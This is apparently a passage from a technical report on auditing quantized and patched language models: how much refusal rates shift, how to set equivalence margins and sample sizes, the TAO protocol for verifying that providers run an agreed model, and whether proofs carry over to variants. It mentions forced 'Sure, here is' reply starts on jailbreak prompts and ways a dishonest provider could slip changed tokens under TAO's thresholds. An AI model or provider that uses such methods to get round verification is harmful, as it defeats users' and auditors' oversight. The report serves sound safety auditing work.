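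Even with the right prompts, a test can miss a change in behavior if it forces how the replies begin. The 10.3-point drop in Llama-3.2-3B's compliance appeared when the model answered jailbreak prompts freely. When Kaya started the replies to the same prompts with "Sure, here is", the drop shrank to 1.3 points and was no longer significant.

Reply length limits coverage too. A test that stops after 50 or 128 tokens can't detect problems that appear only later in a long answer. Opposite shifts on different topics can also cancel out, so an auditor concerned about one topic, such as weapons, needs enough prompts on it to test it separately.

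Rare behaviours are the hardest to rule out. If a variant never shows a behaviour in 500 random prompts, the behaviour's true rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. In a service that answers a million similar prompts a day, that would be up to 6,000 cases daily. If a patch changes the model's behaviour only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, even a very large random sample may not include that phrase.

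## How large a difference is acceptable?

An equivalence test can show that a shift is below 5 points, but people still have to decide whether 5 points is small enough. They often take their tolerances from the noise between versions they already accept, from bounds on rounding error, or from a fixed share of a benchmark score. They can also base a tolerance on the harm a shift would cause, which is harder but answers the question more directly.

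### The noise floor

Someone who already accepts a change of GPU has little reason to object to another change with an equally small effect, and comparing the two effects doesn't require an estimate of harm. Karvonen and colleagues relied on this reasoning for their baseline of two GPU types, as did Gao and colleagues when they accepted both the 16-bit and 32-bit versions of a model.

The floor depends on which versions one accepts as the same model. Kaya's forced-start data on Llama-3.2-3B would support at least three floors for churn: zero from greedy reruns of the same weights, 10.1 per cent from the 8-bit build and 18.9 per cent from sampled reruns. The 4-bit build's churn was 18.5 per cent, which is far too different if the floor comes from the 8-bit build but within the normal range if it comes from sampled reruns.

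A developer can also raise the floor by adding a sloppy set-up to the accepted pool. The floor reflects only what people tolerate now, so if a routine change of chip already made a model more willing to help with weapons, a quantized build with the same increase could pass.

Jia based the tolerance on the uncertainty of the measurements. Two precisions count as consistent if each one's estimate lies inside the other's 95 per cent interval. bf16 failed because its interval ended at 13.4 points, below the FP8 reference's effect of 19.3. Jia fixed the rule in advance, so nobody could fit it to the results. But less data means wider intervals, which makes the rule easier to pass. With the same estimates and less than a third of the data, bf16 would have passed.

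### Rounding bounds for single operations

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check that a provider ran an agreed model, even if the checker's GPU rounds differently. It sets a tolerance for each operator, meaning a single step such as a matrix multiplication, and uses two kinds of bound.

The theoretical bound comes from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. In FP32, each operation adds a relative error of at most $u = 2^{-24}$, or about 0.00000006. If $s$ is the exact sum of $n$ numbers and $\hat s$ is the computed one, then

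$$|\hat s - s| \le \gamma_{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i|, \qquad \gamma_k = \frac{ku}{1-ku}$$

For 4,096 numbers, $\gamma$ is about 0.00024. If their absolute values add up to 100, the result could be off by as much as 0.024. An error that large would require nearly every rounding error to be as large as possible and to shift the result in the same direction. Yao and colleagues therefore prefer a probabilistic version, which treats the errors as independent and as likely to be positive as negative. It replaces $\gamma_k$ with roughly $4u\sqrt{k}$, which is one-sixteenth as large here, and holds with at least 99.93 per cent probability.

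Both versions assume standard rounding, so the experiments ran in FP32 with the tensor cores' faster approximate mode switched off. Providers usually serve language models at lower precision. In pure bf16, where $u$ is 1/256, the worst-case formula gives no bound for a sum of more than 256 terms, though kernels usually avoid this problem by summing in FP32.

The other kind of bound is a measured threshold. Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU, and compared the GPUs' results at every operator. For each percentile of the differences, they took the highest value seen and tripled it as a safety margin. Checking the whole distribution can catch a provider who changes many numbers slightly without exceeding the largest difference seen. For language models, these thresholds were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical bounds.

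The theoretical bounds are too loose to be useful when combined across a whole network. If each of 30 layers could at worst double the error it receives, the bound after the last layer would be about a billion times the initial error. Real errors partly cancel, and the average measured difference stayed roughly flat from the first operator to the last. TAO therefore applies the theoretical bound to only one operator at a time, with inputs that both sides accept. The measured thresholds come from runs of the whole model, so they already include differences carried over from earlier operators.

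A dispute narrows the disagreement down to such an operator:

1. The model's owner publishes commitments to the weights, the list of operators and the measured thresholds.
2. A provider runs a request and posts a commitment to the input and output. The result stands unless someone challenges it within a set time.
3. A challenger who re-runs the request and finds too large a difference opens a dispute. The provider splits the model into consecutive blocks and commits to the values that pass between them.
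4. The challenger picks the first block whose output is out of tolerance, and thereby accepts its inputs. The provider splits that block again, and so on until one operator remains.
5. If the provider's output breaks the theoretical bound, the provider loses. If it breaks only the measured threshold, a committee re-runs the operator and votes.

With two blocks per round, disputes took 11 to 13 rounds, and the challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times the computation of a normal run. The loser forfeits a deposit. If checks catch a cheating provider only 5 per cent of the time, the penalty must be more than 20 times what the provider saves by cheating to make cheating unprofitable.

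Yao and colleagues also attacked their own system by changing the numbers at many operators at once, always within the tolerance, to try to make a model choose a different output. No attack succeeded against the measured thresholds, even when the thresholds were three times as loose. On Qwen3-8B, up to 2.4 per cent of attacks succeeded against the probabilistic bound and up to 12.6 per cent against the worst-case bound.

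A dishonest provider might face an easier task than the one tested in these attacks. Yao and colleagues drew the target tokens at random from large groups, and even the closest group trailed the model's own choice by about 18 logits on average. Under the measured thresholds, the attack narrowed the gap by 0.77 logits. If the decision margins that Cooper and colleagues measured are typical, very roughly 5 to 13 per cent of tokens have a runner-up less than 0.77 logits behind, and a provider might be able to switch those tokens undetected. Yao and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on a rule for choosing between nearly tied tokens, which would leave less room for this.

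Tight thresholds also cause false alarms when a new chip or library rounds differently from those used in calibration, and they can still miss faults smaller than one rounding step, like those Chen planted. More importantly for quantized models, TAO, like replay with a seed, checks the computation and not the behaviour, so a provider can declare a 4-bit build as a separate model with its own thresholds, even if that build refuses fewer requests than the original.

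### A share of the benchmark score

MLPerf Inference, a set of industry speed tests for AI hardware, has to prevent participants from sacrificing accuracy for speed. According to *Submission Guidelines*, a guide for participants, an entry in the "closed" division must reach 99 or 99.9 per cent of the reference accuracy, depending on the test, and may not alter the weights except by quantizing them. Entries that fail either condition can still be submitted to the "open" division.

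According to an account of an earlier round by Dell Technologies, which takes part in the tests, the closed division allows calibration (using sample data to choose how to round values) but not retraining. The open division allows retraining and has no accuracy target, but participants must report the accuracy they got.

The reference is sometimes a lower-precision model. For the DeepSeek-R1 test, MLCommons, the group that runs MLPerf, set the closed division's target at 99 per cent of the FP8 version's accuracy. In a faster version of this test, a small add-on guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks the guesses. MLCommons (2026) forbids participants from fine-tuning or quantizing this add-on and keeps the previous round's accuracy metrics.

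These rules exist so that companies can compare speeds on equal terms. Using the 99 per cent target for safety would be a mistake, because it allows the largest proportional increase in failures where failures are rarest. The table applies the target to refusals of harmful requests.

| Reference model refuses | Variant may refuse as few as | Harmful requests answered, before | Harmful requests answered, after | Increase |
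|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.5% | 50% | 50.5% | 1.01 times |
| 90% | 89.1% | 10% | 10.9% | 1.09 times |
| 99% | 98.0% | 1% | 2.0% | 2 times |
| 99.9% | 98.9% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 11 times |

A permitted loss set as a fixed share of the reference score can also be smaller than the noise. Yuan and colleagues found that changing the GPU set-up alone moved one reasoning model's score on 500 maths problems by about 1 point. If the reference scores 90 per cent, the 99 per cent target allows a loss of 0.9 points, so an honest entry could fail a test of that size by chance. The 99.9 per cent target would allow a loss of less than half a problem.

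Another approach is to list the permitted changes instead of setting a numerical limit. EEMBC, a benchmarking group for embedded processors, describes "model equivalency rules" for MLPerf Tiny, which tests very small devices. The rules specify which transformations participants may apply to the 32-bit models. A list is easy to enforce, but it doesn't limit how much the changes affect a model's behavior, and two builds made with the same permitted method can behave very differently.

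### Margins based on harm

Suppose a service receives 10,000 harmful requests a day and its operator decides that 100 extra harmful replies a day would be the most it could accept. The margin is then

$$m = \frac{\text{acceptable extra harmful replies}}{\text{harmful requests}} = \frac{100}{10{,}000} = 1 \text{ point}$$

A service with a million such requests a day and the same limit would need a margin of 0.01 points. The same build could therefore be acceptable for a small company's internal assistant but not for a popular public one. The limit should also depend on what the replies contain, because 100 extra insults do much less damage than 100 extra pieces of working malware. Similarly, in drug trials, researchers have to justify the largest loss of benefit they would accept before they can claim that a new drug is no worse than an established one.

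The weakness of this approach is that operators may not know how many harmful requests they receive, whether the test prompts resemble those requests, or how often a harmful reply leads to actual harm. A margin based on bad guesses can look more scientific than it is, but the guesses are visible, so others can dispute them.

Neither of the two main studies of refusal after quantization derived its cut-offs in this way.

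| Study | Label | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Kaya | Equivalent | 90% interval for the shift lies within 5 points either way |
| Kadadekar | Hidden danger | Refusals fall by at least 10 points; quality stays within 2 points |
| Kadadekar | Near-hidden danger | Refusals fall by at least 10 points; quality stays within 5 points |
| Kadadekar | Over-refusal | Refusals rise by at least 5 points; quality falls by at least 5 points |

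Kaya fixed the main tests and decision rules in advance but gives no reason for choosing 5 points. Kadadekar calls the bands "practical deployment tolerances" and did not run a formal equivalence test on every build.

The exact cut-offs affect the results. Of the nine builds that Kadadekar lists as hidden dangers, only six would remain if the cut-off for refusals were 15 points instead of 10. A 2-bit build of Mistral-7B had its refusal rate fall by 11.4 points but was put in the milder category because its quality score fell by 2.12 points, just over the limit of 2. The over-refusal rule has a larger gap, because a build that refused 20 points more often but still wrote well would not trigger it.

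Round numbers like these are reasonable for picking out large effects in a study, but much less suitable for deciding whether to release a model. A model that refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests could go from answering 5 per cent of them to nearly 15 per cent, almost three times as many, without reaching Kadadekar's 10-point cut-off.

### How many prompts does a margin require?

The smaller the margin, the more prompts an auditor needs. Suppose that both versions answer the same $n$ prompts, that the churn is $d$, and that the true shift is zero. The standard error of the measured shift is then $\sqrt{d/n}$. To pass, the 90 per cent interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate, must fit inside the margin $m$. The estimate itself will land within 1.282 standard errors of zero 80 per cent of the time. The variant therefore has an 80 per cent chance of passing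 if the margin equals the sum of these two distances, which gives

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2\, d}{m^2}$$

The table shows the approximate number of prompts for three levels of churn. In Kaya's forced-start test, the 8-bit build of Qwen3-4B had 3 per cent churn and the 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B had 18.5 per cent.

| Churn | 5-point margin | 2-point margin | 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
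| 3% | 103 | 640 | 2,570 |
| 10% | 343 | 2,140 | 8,560 |
| 18.5% | 634 | 3,960 | 15,840 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. With 10 per cent churn, a margin of 0.2 points would require about 214,000 prompts. The smallest figure in the table is unreliable because 3 per cent churn on 103 prompts changes only about three outcomes, which is too few for the normal approximation behind the formula.

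By this measure, Kaya's 562 prompts were slightly too few for a 5-point margin at the highest churn. Kadadekar's listed refusal changes are all multiples of 1/220, which suggests 220 prompts per build. That would be enough for a margin of about 6 points at 10 per cent churn.

MLPerf already does a similar calculation for speed. One version of its rules requires 23,886 queries to check that 90 per cent of responses arrive on time, with a margin of half a percentage point and 99 per cent confidence.

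Real audits often need more prompts than the formula gives. With 10 per cent churn and a 5-point margin, a true shift of 2 points raises the number from 343 to about 685, because the shift is then only 3 points from the margin. A weak judge increases the number even more. Kaya's judge would measure a true shift of 5 points as only about 2.25, so the auditor would have to use 2.25 points as the margin, which takes about 1,690 prompts.

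Rewordings of the same request don't count as fully separate prompts either. Kaya used SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests with many rewordings, and grouped all versions of each of its 120 questions into one cluster when computing the intervals.

Prompts that a model nearly always refuses make the test too easy to pass, because they produce little churn, so even a small sample gives a narrow interval.

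### Rare and severe failures

A margin on the average rate does little to protect against rare disasters. Suppose a model gives usable weapons instructions in 1 of 100,000 relevant requests, and its variant does so in 1 of 1,000. The rate has risen a hundredfold, but the increase is less than 0.1 percentage points, well within a 1-point margin.

For such failures, the auditor should limit the variant's own rate instead of its difference from the reference model. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

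$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. Whether this is low enough depends on how much harm a failure would cause and how many requests the model receives.

A rule that allows no failures rejects some good variants. A variant with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, would fail the test about a quarter of the time. The auditor could instead allow one failure in about 4,750 trials, which supports the same limit, and this variant would then pass 92 per cent of the time. The auditor has to choose the rule before the test, because adding trials after a failure until the total looks acceptable would invalidate the 95 per cent confidence level.

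The trials also have to be independent. If failures depend mostly on the prompt, ten replies to each of 300 prompts give evidence closer to that of 300 trials than 3,000, so a clean result limits the failure rate to only about 1 per cent. If the judge misses half of all failures, a clean result on 3,000 independent trials limits the true rate to 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1.

### Separate and one-sided margins

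Applying the same two-sided margin to every measure would reject some builds for changes that most users would welcome. For example, a 5-point margin would reject Kaya's 4-bit build of Qwen3-4B because it refused only 12.4 per cent of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while the original refused 21.0 per cent.

A one-sided margin that limits only increases in harmful compliance would accept the 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B, even though that build also refused more of the harmless requests. Kaya did not plan the comparisons on harmless prompts in advance, so they are better treated as illustrations than as firm results.

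The auditor can set a one-sided margin for each kind of error, with one upper limit on the increase in harmful compliance and another on the increase in refusals of harmless requests. With 10 per cent churn, no true shift and a 5-point margin, each one-sided test needs about 248 prompts, compared with 343 for a two-sided equivalence test. However, one-sided tests show only that the variant is not worse by more than the margin, not that it behaves the same.

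Different behaviours should also have different margins. A 5-point increase in swearing may be tolerable in a product where a 0.1-point increase in help with weapons is not. But each added test gives a variant another chance to fail. If a variant has no true shift in any of five behaviours, and each test has an 80 per cent chance of passing it, the chance of passing all five is only 33 per cent if the tests are independent. Raising that to 80 per cent takes about 57 per cent more prompts per test. The risk of wrongly approving a bad variant doesn't grow in the same way, because the variant has to pass every test.

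### Who should set the margin?

Engineers who write kernels are well placed to decide how much rounding error is normal, but they have no special authority to decide how many extra harmful replies the public should accept. The developer isn't a neutral judge either, since a looser margin makes it easier to ship a cheaper build. The developer's customers may care about accuracy and cost but not about harm to third parties.

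It would be sensible for the developer to propose the margins and show the calculation behind them, and for a regulator or independent auditor to approve them before anyone runs the test. Some laws set their own thresholds for changed models, and these margins can't override them. In TAO, the model's owner publishes the measured thresholds, and anyone with the right GPUs can repeat the measurements. No experiment can check a harm-based margin in the same way, because the margin includes a judgement about how much harm is acceptable.

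Whoever sets the margin also needs a rule about repeated attempts. Suppose a developer makes 20 builds whose true shifts are all exactly at the limit. Each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent if the tests are independent. Testing the chosen build again on new prompts would catch most such cases. The margin should also apply to the total change since the audit, because small permitted shifts can add up.

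The margin shouldn't depend on the budget. If the harm calculation gives a margin of 1 point but the auditor can afford only 343 prompts, the auditor can still publish the interval, and readers can see that it doesn't rule out a shift of more than 1 point.

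## When does an audit of one variant hold for another?

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) say in *Provably Safe Model Updates* that a complete re-evaluation after each update is often impractical, because it is expensive and the data it needs sometimes no longer exists. Some audit findings carry over to a variant without a new test, but most findings about behaviour don't.

### Shared history and identical outputs

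Audit findings about how a developer made a checkpoint also hold for every variant derived from it. If the developer trained the checkpoint on medical records, every variant comes from a model trained on those records. If the training took $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, producing any variant took at least that many.

Negative findings carry over less reliably. If an audit found no medical records in a model's training data, that finding still holds for a copy made by plain rounding. But AWQ and GPTQ also use sample text to choose the rounded values, and fine-tuning adds training data, so the finding holds for those variants only if the added text contains no medical records either. Similarly, an upper limit on training compute has to include any compute the patch added.

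If a variant's outputs are identical to the last bit for the same inputs and settings, every finding based on those outputs carries over, including what the auditor inferred about other prompts. Suppose the audited model complied with 25 of 500 randomly chosen harmful prompts, and a recompiled version returns the same bits on all 500. Auditing the recompiled version would have produced the same 25 failures and the same confidence interval, so the evidence about untested prompts is equally good for both. This does not hold if someone who knew the 500 prompts made sure the variant matched on them.

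Quantized and patched models almost never give identical bits, so behavioural findings need a further argument.

### The margin argument

The earlier link between ε-equivalence and top-1 equivalence is useful here. If no logit moves by more than $t$, a decision margin above $2t$ keeps the reference model's top token $a$ ahead of any other token $b$:

$$z'_a \ge z_a - t, \qquad z'_b \le z_b + t$$

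$$z'_a - z'_b \;\ge\; (z_a - z_b) - 2t \;>\; 0$$

With greedy decoding, this argument extends to whole replies. If the margin is above $2t$ at every token, the variant picks the same first token, so it has the same preceding text when it picks the second, and so on to the end. But long replies rarely meet this condition. By the earlier estimate, about $0.1x$ of tokens have a margin below $x$. If $t$ is 0.03, then 0.6 per cent of tokens have a margin below $2t$, and only 46 per cent of 128-token replies contain no such tokens. The argument works best for single-token answers, such as those to multiple-choice questions.

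The hard part is finding a $t$ that holds for every prompt, because the largest shift on the tested prompts doesn't limit the shift on others. A proof has to work through the network layer by layer. Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, replaces each activation with a range and computes the widest range that the next layer could produce. *SafeAdapt* (2026), a paper on safe updates in reinforcement learning, notes that these ranges get looser as networks get deeper. The worst case can grow at every layer, as with the rounding bounds discussed earlier, so the final limit may be far larger than most decision margins.

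Measurements can at least show how large $t$ would have to be. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) looked for changed decisions, or flips, in quantized builds of the model Clef-flash, and recorded the probability $p$ that the original had given each answer that changed. The original's margin was at least $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and a flip means that some logit moved by at least half of that. The last column of the table applies this formula to the changed answer with the highest $p$ in each build.

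| Build | Highest original confidence among flips | Smallest possible $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 (8-bit) | 66.3% | 0.34 |
| FP8 | 86.7% | 0.94 |
| Q4_K_M (about 4-bit) | 94.1% | 1.38 |
| NVFP4 (NVIDIA's 4-bit floating-point format) | 96.9% | 1.72 |

A guarantee for the NVFP4 build would have to exclude every answer with a margin below about 3.4, and another set of questions might raise that figure. But the build changed only 11 of the 18,125 answers to which the original model gave a probability of at least 90 per cent.

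Margins are therefore more useful for deciding what to retest than for avoiding a retest. The original model gave its top answer a probability below 70 per cent on only 16.3 per cent of the questions, but those questions included 86 to 100 per cent of each build's flips. An auditor who kept the original's probabilities could rerun those questions first, along with a random sample of the rest to look for other flips.

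*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) replaces the fixed limit $t$ with a probability. It studies reward models, which score replies so that developers can train other models, and treats the effect of quantization on a margin $m$ as random noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance of a flip is then

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. A margin of $2\sigma$ would flip 2.3 per cent of the time. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 88.9 and 100 per cent of flips had margins below $2\sigma$.

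This describes well where flips happen, but relying on it to estimate a refusal rate would be risky. When the margins are balanced, noise with a mean of zero flips equally many decisions in each direction, but Llama-3.2-3B's 4-bit build changed from compliance to refusal four times as often as the reverse. The formula's errors also vary by setting. It predicted too many flips in four further settings that *The Vulnerability Window* tested, while Kaya cites a 2026 study by Razan and Shivam in which a model of random weight noise predicted too few. That study did find that the original model's weakest refusals were the most likely to break.

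A margin check on one set of prompts may also be a poor guide to another set. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of a small model that makes decisions in a single pass, the margin was below 1 for 4 per cent of items resembling the model's training tasks and for 59 per cent of items from public test sets. The same quantization recipe therefore changed many more decisions on the public sets.

Sampling weakens the argument further, because even an unlikely token gets picked sometimes. If no logit moves by more than $t$, a token's probability can change by at most a factor of $e^{2t}$. Over 500 tokens with $t = 0.03$, the limit on the change in the whole sequence's probability is a factor of $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion. A useful limit has to use the average change per token instead of the largest.

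### The probability argument

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, provides such an average. With $P$ and $Q$ again standing for the reference model's and the variant's distributions over replies, the divergence of the variant from the reference is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_y Q(y)\,\ln\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}$$

in units called nats. It is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm turns the divergence of a whole reply into a sum over tokens. At an average of 0.001 nats per token, a 500-token reply has a total of 0.5 nats.

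Suppose the audited model fails on 0.1 per cent of replies, so $p = 0.001$, and call the variant's unknown failure rate $q$. Among the failures, the sum above equals $q\ln(q/p)$ plus $q$ times the divergence between the two models' distributions over failures alone. That second part can't be negative. The same holds for the replies that aren't failures, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) \;\ge\; q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

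This is a special case of the data-processing inequality, under which sorting outcomes into groups can't increase the divergence between two distributions. If the left side is 0.5 nats and $p = 0.001$, the largest possible $q$ is 12.75 per cent.

Pinsker's inequality is simpler but looser. It replaces the right-hand side with $2(q-p)^2$. To see that this is never larger, subtract it from the right-hand side and treat the result as a function of $q$. At $q = p$, both the function and its slope are zero. Its second derivative is $\frac{1}{q(1-q)} - 4$, which is never negative because $q(1-q)$ is at most a quarter. The function therefore never falls below zero, and

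$$|q - p| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)} = \sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$$

This guarantees only that the variant fails on at most 50.1 per cent of replies. Pinsker's inequality gives a much weaker bound because it does not account for how rare the failure was originally.

Neither figure is a forecast. A variant would reach 12.75 per cent only if its entire difference from the original consisted of additional failures. Ordinary rounding is unlikely to cause that, but the divergence alone isn't enough to rule it out.

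Testing the variant directly gives a better limit for very little work. The last column of this table shows how many replies, with no failures, the auditor would need from the variant to establish the data-processing inequality's limit with 95 per cent confidence.

| KL per token | KL over 500 tokens | Limit from Pinsker | Limit from data processing | Replies without a failure for the same limit |
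|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | None | 80% | 2 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 50% | 13% | 22 |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 16% | 2.3% | 130 |
| 0.00001 | 0.005 | 5.1% | 0.56% | 537 |

The divergence would have to be below 0.0000008 nats per token to guarantee that the failure rate at most doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. Measuring it that precisely could easily take more work than checking 3,000 replies, which would support a limit of 0.1 per cent directly.

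The divergence must also be averaged over the variant's own replies to the kind of prompt on which the auditor measured failures. Averaging over the reference model's replies instead gives $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, and 0.5 nats then allows a failure rate of about 40 per cent. Kaya's measurements of text prediction have this second form and use harmless prompts, so they are only a rough guide. Llama-3.2-3B's 4-bit build lost 0.038 nats per token, the least of the three models. That would come to 19 nats over 500 tokens, and beyond $\ln(1/p) = 6.9$ nats the data-processing inequality allows a variant to fail every time.

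The one real advantage of the probability argument over a retest is that it covers every behaviour, including those nobody thought to test. When no guarantee is needed, the divergence may still help predict how many decisions will change. Dutta and colleagues found that the two are correlated, and *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) studies the relationship in more detail.

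### Does a proof cover the machine that runs the model?

A mathematical proof about a small network may not hold on new hardware, even though the weights don't change. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard (2020) warned in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that ignoring rounding can make a verifier's claims wrong.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a theoretically sound verifier is not necessarily practically sound. A theoretically sound verifier gives correct bounds on the real-valued function. A practically sound one gives correct bounds on everything the deployed network can return, including any result that could occur if the order of the arithmetic varies.

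For example, suppose a network has to add 10, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 in arithmetic that keeps two significant digits. A verifier rounds its lower bound down and its upper bound up at every step. If it adds the three small numbers first, it gets exactly 1.2, and adding 10 gives bounds of 11 and 12, which correctly enclose the real-valued sum of 11.2. But a chip that starts with 10 and adds 0.4 gets 10.4, which it rounds to 10. The same happens at the next two additions, so its output is 10, outside the proven range.

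Three of the paper's propositions describe when this can happen:

- Interval bounds always contain the exact value. They also contain the lowest floating-point result if the verifier adds in the order that produces that result, and likewise for the highest (Proposition 6.1). In the example, a verifier that starts with 10 gets a range of 10 to 13, which covers both chips.
- If the hardware may add in any order, there is always some input and some verifier order for which the bounds miss a possible output (Proposition 6.2).
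- Obvious candidates, such as adding from the largest number to the smallest, don't always find the lowest result (Proposition 6.3).

Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard in general. Making the verifier's arithmetic more precise doesn't help, because the proof would still be about a different calculation from the one the chip performs.

The first proposition also shows how to get bounds that hold for the deployed network. If the system is deterministic and its order of operations is known, a verifier can follow that order and the system's precision and rounding rules. This is a second use for the deterministic kernels described earlier, but the proof then covers only one set of kernels. When the host moves to a new chip, someone has to redo the bounds even though no weight has changed.

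Another option is to prove a larger lead than necessary. If a proof shows that the correct answer leads by at least 0.5, and a separate calculation shows that changing the order of arithmetic moves each output by at most 0.1, the correct answer still leads by at least 0.3 on every chip. This is the margin argument again, and it is feasible for a small network where rounding bounds are tight.

Jia and Rinard suggest quantized networks as a third option, because integer arithmetic avoids floating-point error. This works only if the whole network uses integer arithmetic, and the INT8 language models that Chen tested did not use it throughout.

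### Reusing a proof for a quantized network

Quantization changes the real-valued function too, so the old proof no longer applies as it stands, but reusing parts of it can still save work. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee et al., 2023) describes IVAN, a tool that reuses the structure of an earlier proof. This type of verifier first tries to prove a property for all permitted inputs at once. If the bounds are too loose, it picks a ReLU, treats the cases where it is on and off separately, and repeats this until every case is settled. IVAN records which of these splits helped with the original network and starts from them when verifying the modified one.

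IVAN uses the original network's proof to speed up verification of a changed network, but it must check every case on the changed network, which still needs its own proof. In one worked example, IVAN needs three bound calculations, while verifying the changed network from scratch takes nine. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on aircraft collision-avoidance networks.

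Randomized smoothing allows a more direct transfer, with a statistical guarantee instead of a strict proof. The method adds random noise to an input many times and returns the class that the network picks most often. If the network picks that class with probability at least $p_A$, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, no change to the input shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ can alter the result. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, carry this guarantee over to a quantized network by measuring how often the two networks disagree on the same noisy inputs. If they disagree at most a share $\zeta$ of the time, the quantized network picks the class with probability at least $p_A - \zeta$, so its guaranteed radius is

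$$R' = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A - \zeta)$$

For INT8 builds of two image classifiers, the average limit on the disagreement $\zeta$ was 0.009 for one and 0.006 for the other. With $\sigma = 1$ and $p_A = 0.9$, a disagreement of 0.009 reduces the guaranteed radius from 1.28 to 1.23. With $p_A = 0.505$, the same disagreement would eliminate the guarantee.

Measuring the disagreement takes less computation than measuring $p_A$ again, because estimating a rate near zero takes far fewer samples than estimating one near a half. For one classifier of small images, this cut the certification time from 2.91 hours to 0.71, a factor of 4.1. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, certification was only 1.24 to 1.33 times faster. For a network with a fifth of its weights removed, the method sometimes took longer than certifying it from scratch.

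By the same reasoning, a refusal rate can't rise or fall by more than the churn. But the churn in Kaya's 4-bit builds was far higher than these disagreement rates. An auditor would also need the variant's replies to measure churn, and could use them to count the refusals directly.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* finds a safe region of weights before anyone makes a variant, which reverses the usual order. The region contains the original weights, and one proof covers every variant whose weights fall inside it. The simplest such region is a list of permitted ranges, one for each weight. Suppose each of the four example weights may move by up to 0.01. Rounding them to 8 bits moves none by more than 0.003, so the proof covers that build. Rounding them to 4 bits moves two of them by 0.03, which puts that build outside the region. It might still be safe, but it would need its own proof.

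The region also handles small changes that add up, because the guarantee holds after any number of patches if the final weights are still inside. If a patch would leave the region, the developer can move it back to the nearest point within, though this may weaken its effect. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, hate-speech detection and adaptation to new languages. Their guarantee concerns an average over a kind of input, which they estimate from samples, so it has a small chance of being wrong. It also depends on the same layer-by-layer bounds that get looser with depth, which limits the region's size. Peng and colleagues describe a similar-looking "safety basin", but they support it with random tests instead of a proof.

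*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) shows how limited these savings can be. It studies templates, which are ranges of activations at a middle layer that a verifier has already shown to be safe for the rest of the network. If a new case falls inside a template, the verifier can stop at that layer. The share of cases that did so varied greatly with how the network had been trained, and when it was too low, looking up the templates made verification slower. A template has to be wide enough to cover many cases but narrow enough for the verifier to prove safe, which is hardest when different cases leave different ReLUs undecided. The paper's own method, which decides in advance whether templates are worth using, was on average only 1.13 times as fast as the earlier one.

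The networks in that study had seven layers of 200 neurons each. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers certificate transfer only for pruned networks, and its main digit classifier has 96 hidden neurons. Chat models have no such proofs that could be reused for a variant.

### Do limits on capability carry over better than refusal rates?

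Some audits report an upper limit on what a model can do, for instance that it solves no more than 20 per cent of a set of dangerous biology problems. Such a limit might seem more likely to hold after quantization than a refusal rate. Rounding discards information, so a quantized model should contain no more knowledge than the original, whereas its refusal rate could rise or fall.

Some of the evidence fits. Red Hat's quantized builds lost at most a few per cent of the original's average scores. Kaya's three models all predicted text less well at 4 bits, while compliance moved in both directions. However, Kaya's measure couldn't easily have shown an improvement. It scores each build on how well it predicts the original model's replies, so a build that wrote better replies would also score worse. Kaya acknowledges this bias towards the original and didn't test ability on tasks.

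Even if rounding never adds knowledge, the finding can fail to carry over for several reasons, the most important of which is refusal. If the audited model scored 20 per cent but refused half of the dangerous questions, its score partly reflects those refusals. A variant that refuses less often could score higher without knowing anything more. Unless the auditor first found a way to stop the model from refusing, the measured capability limit is therefore only as stable as the refusal rate.

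Rounding can also undo a small patch, as it did in the example with four weights. If a developer had used such a patch to remove a dangerous skill, the skill might return in the 4-bit build. Cheaper builds also allow more attempts. If one attempt succeeds 1 per cent of the time and a quantized build costs a quarter as much to run, someone with the same budget could make four attempts instead of one and succeed at least once 3.9 per cent of the time, assuming the attempts are independent.

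Unlike quantization or recompilation, fine-tuning is often meant to add a skill. If a model is fine-tuned on biology papers, a limit on its abilities measured beforehand is weak evidence of what it can do afterwards.

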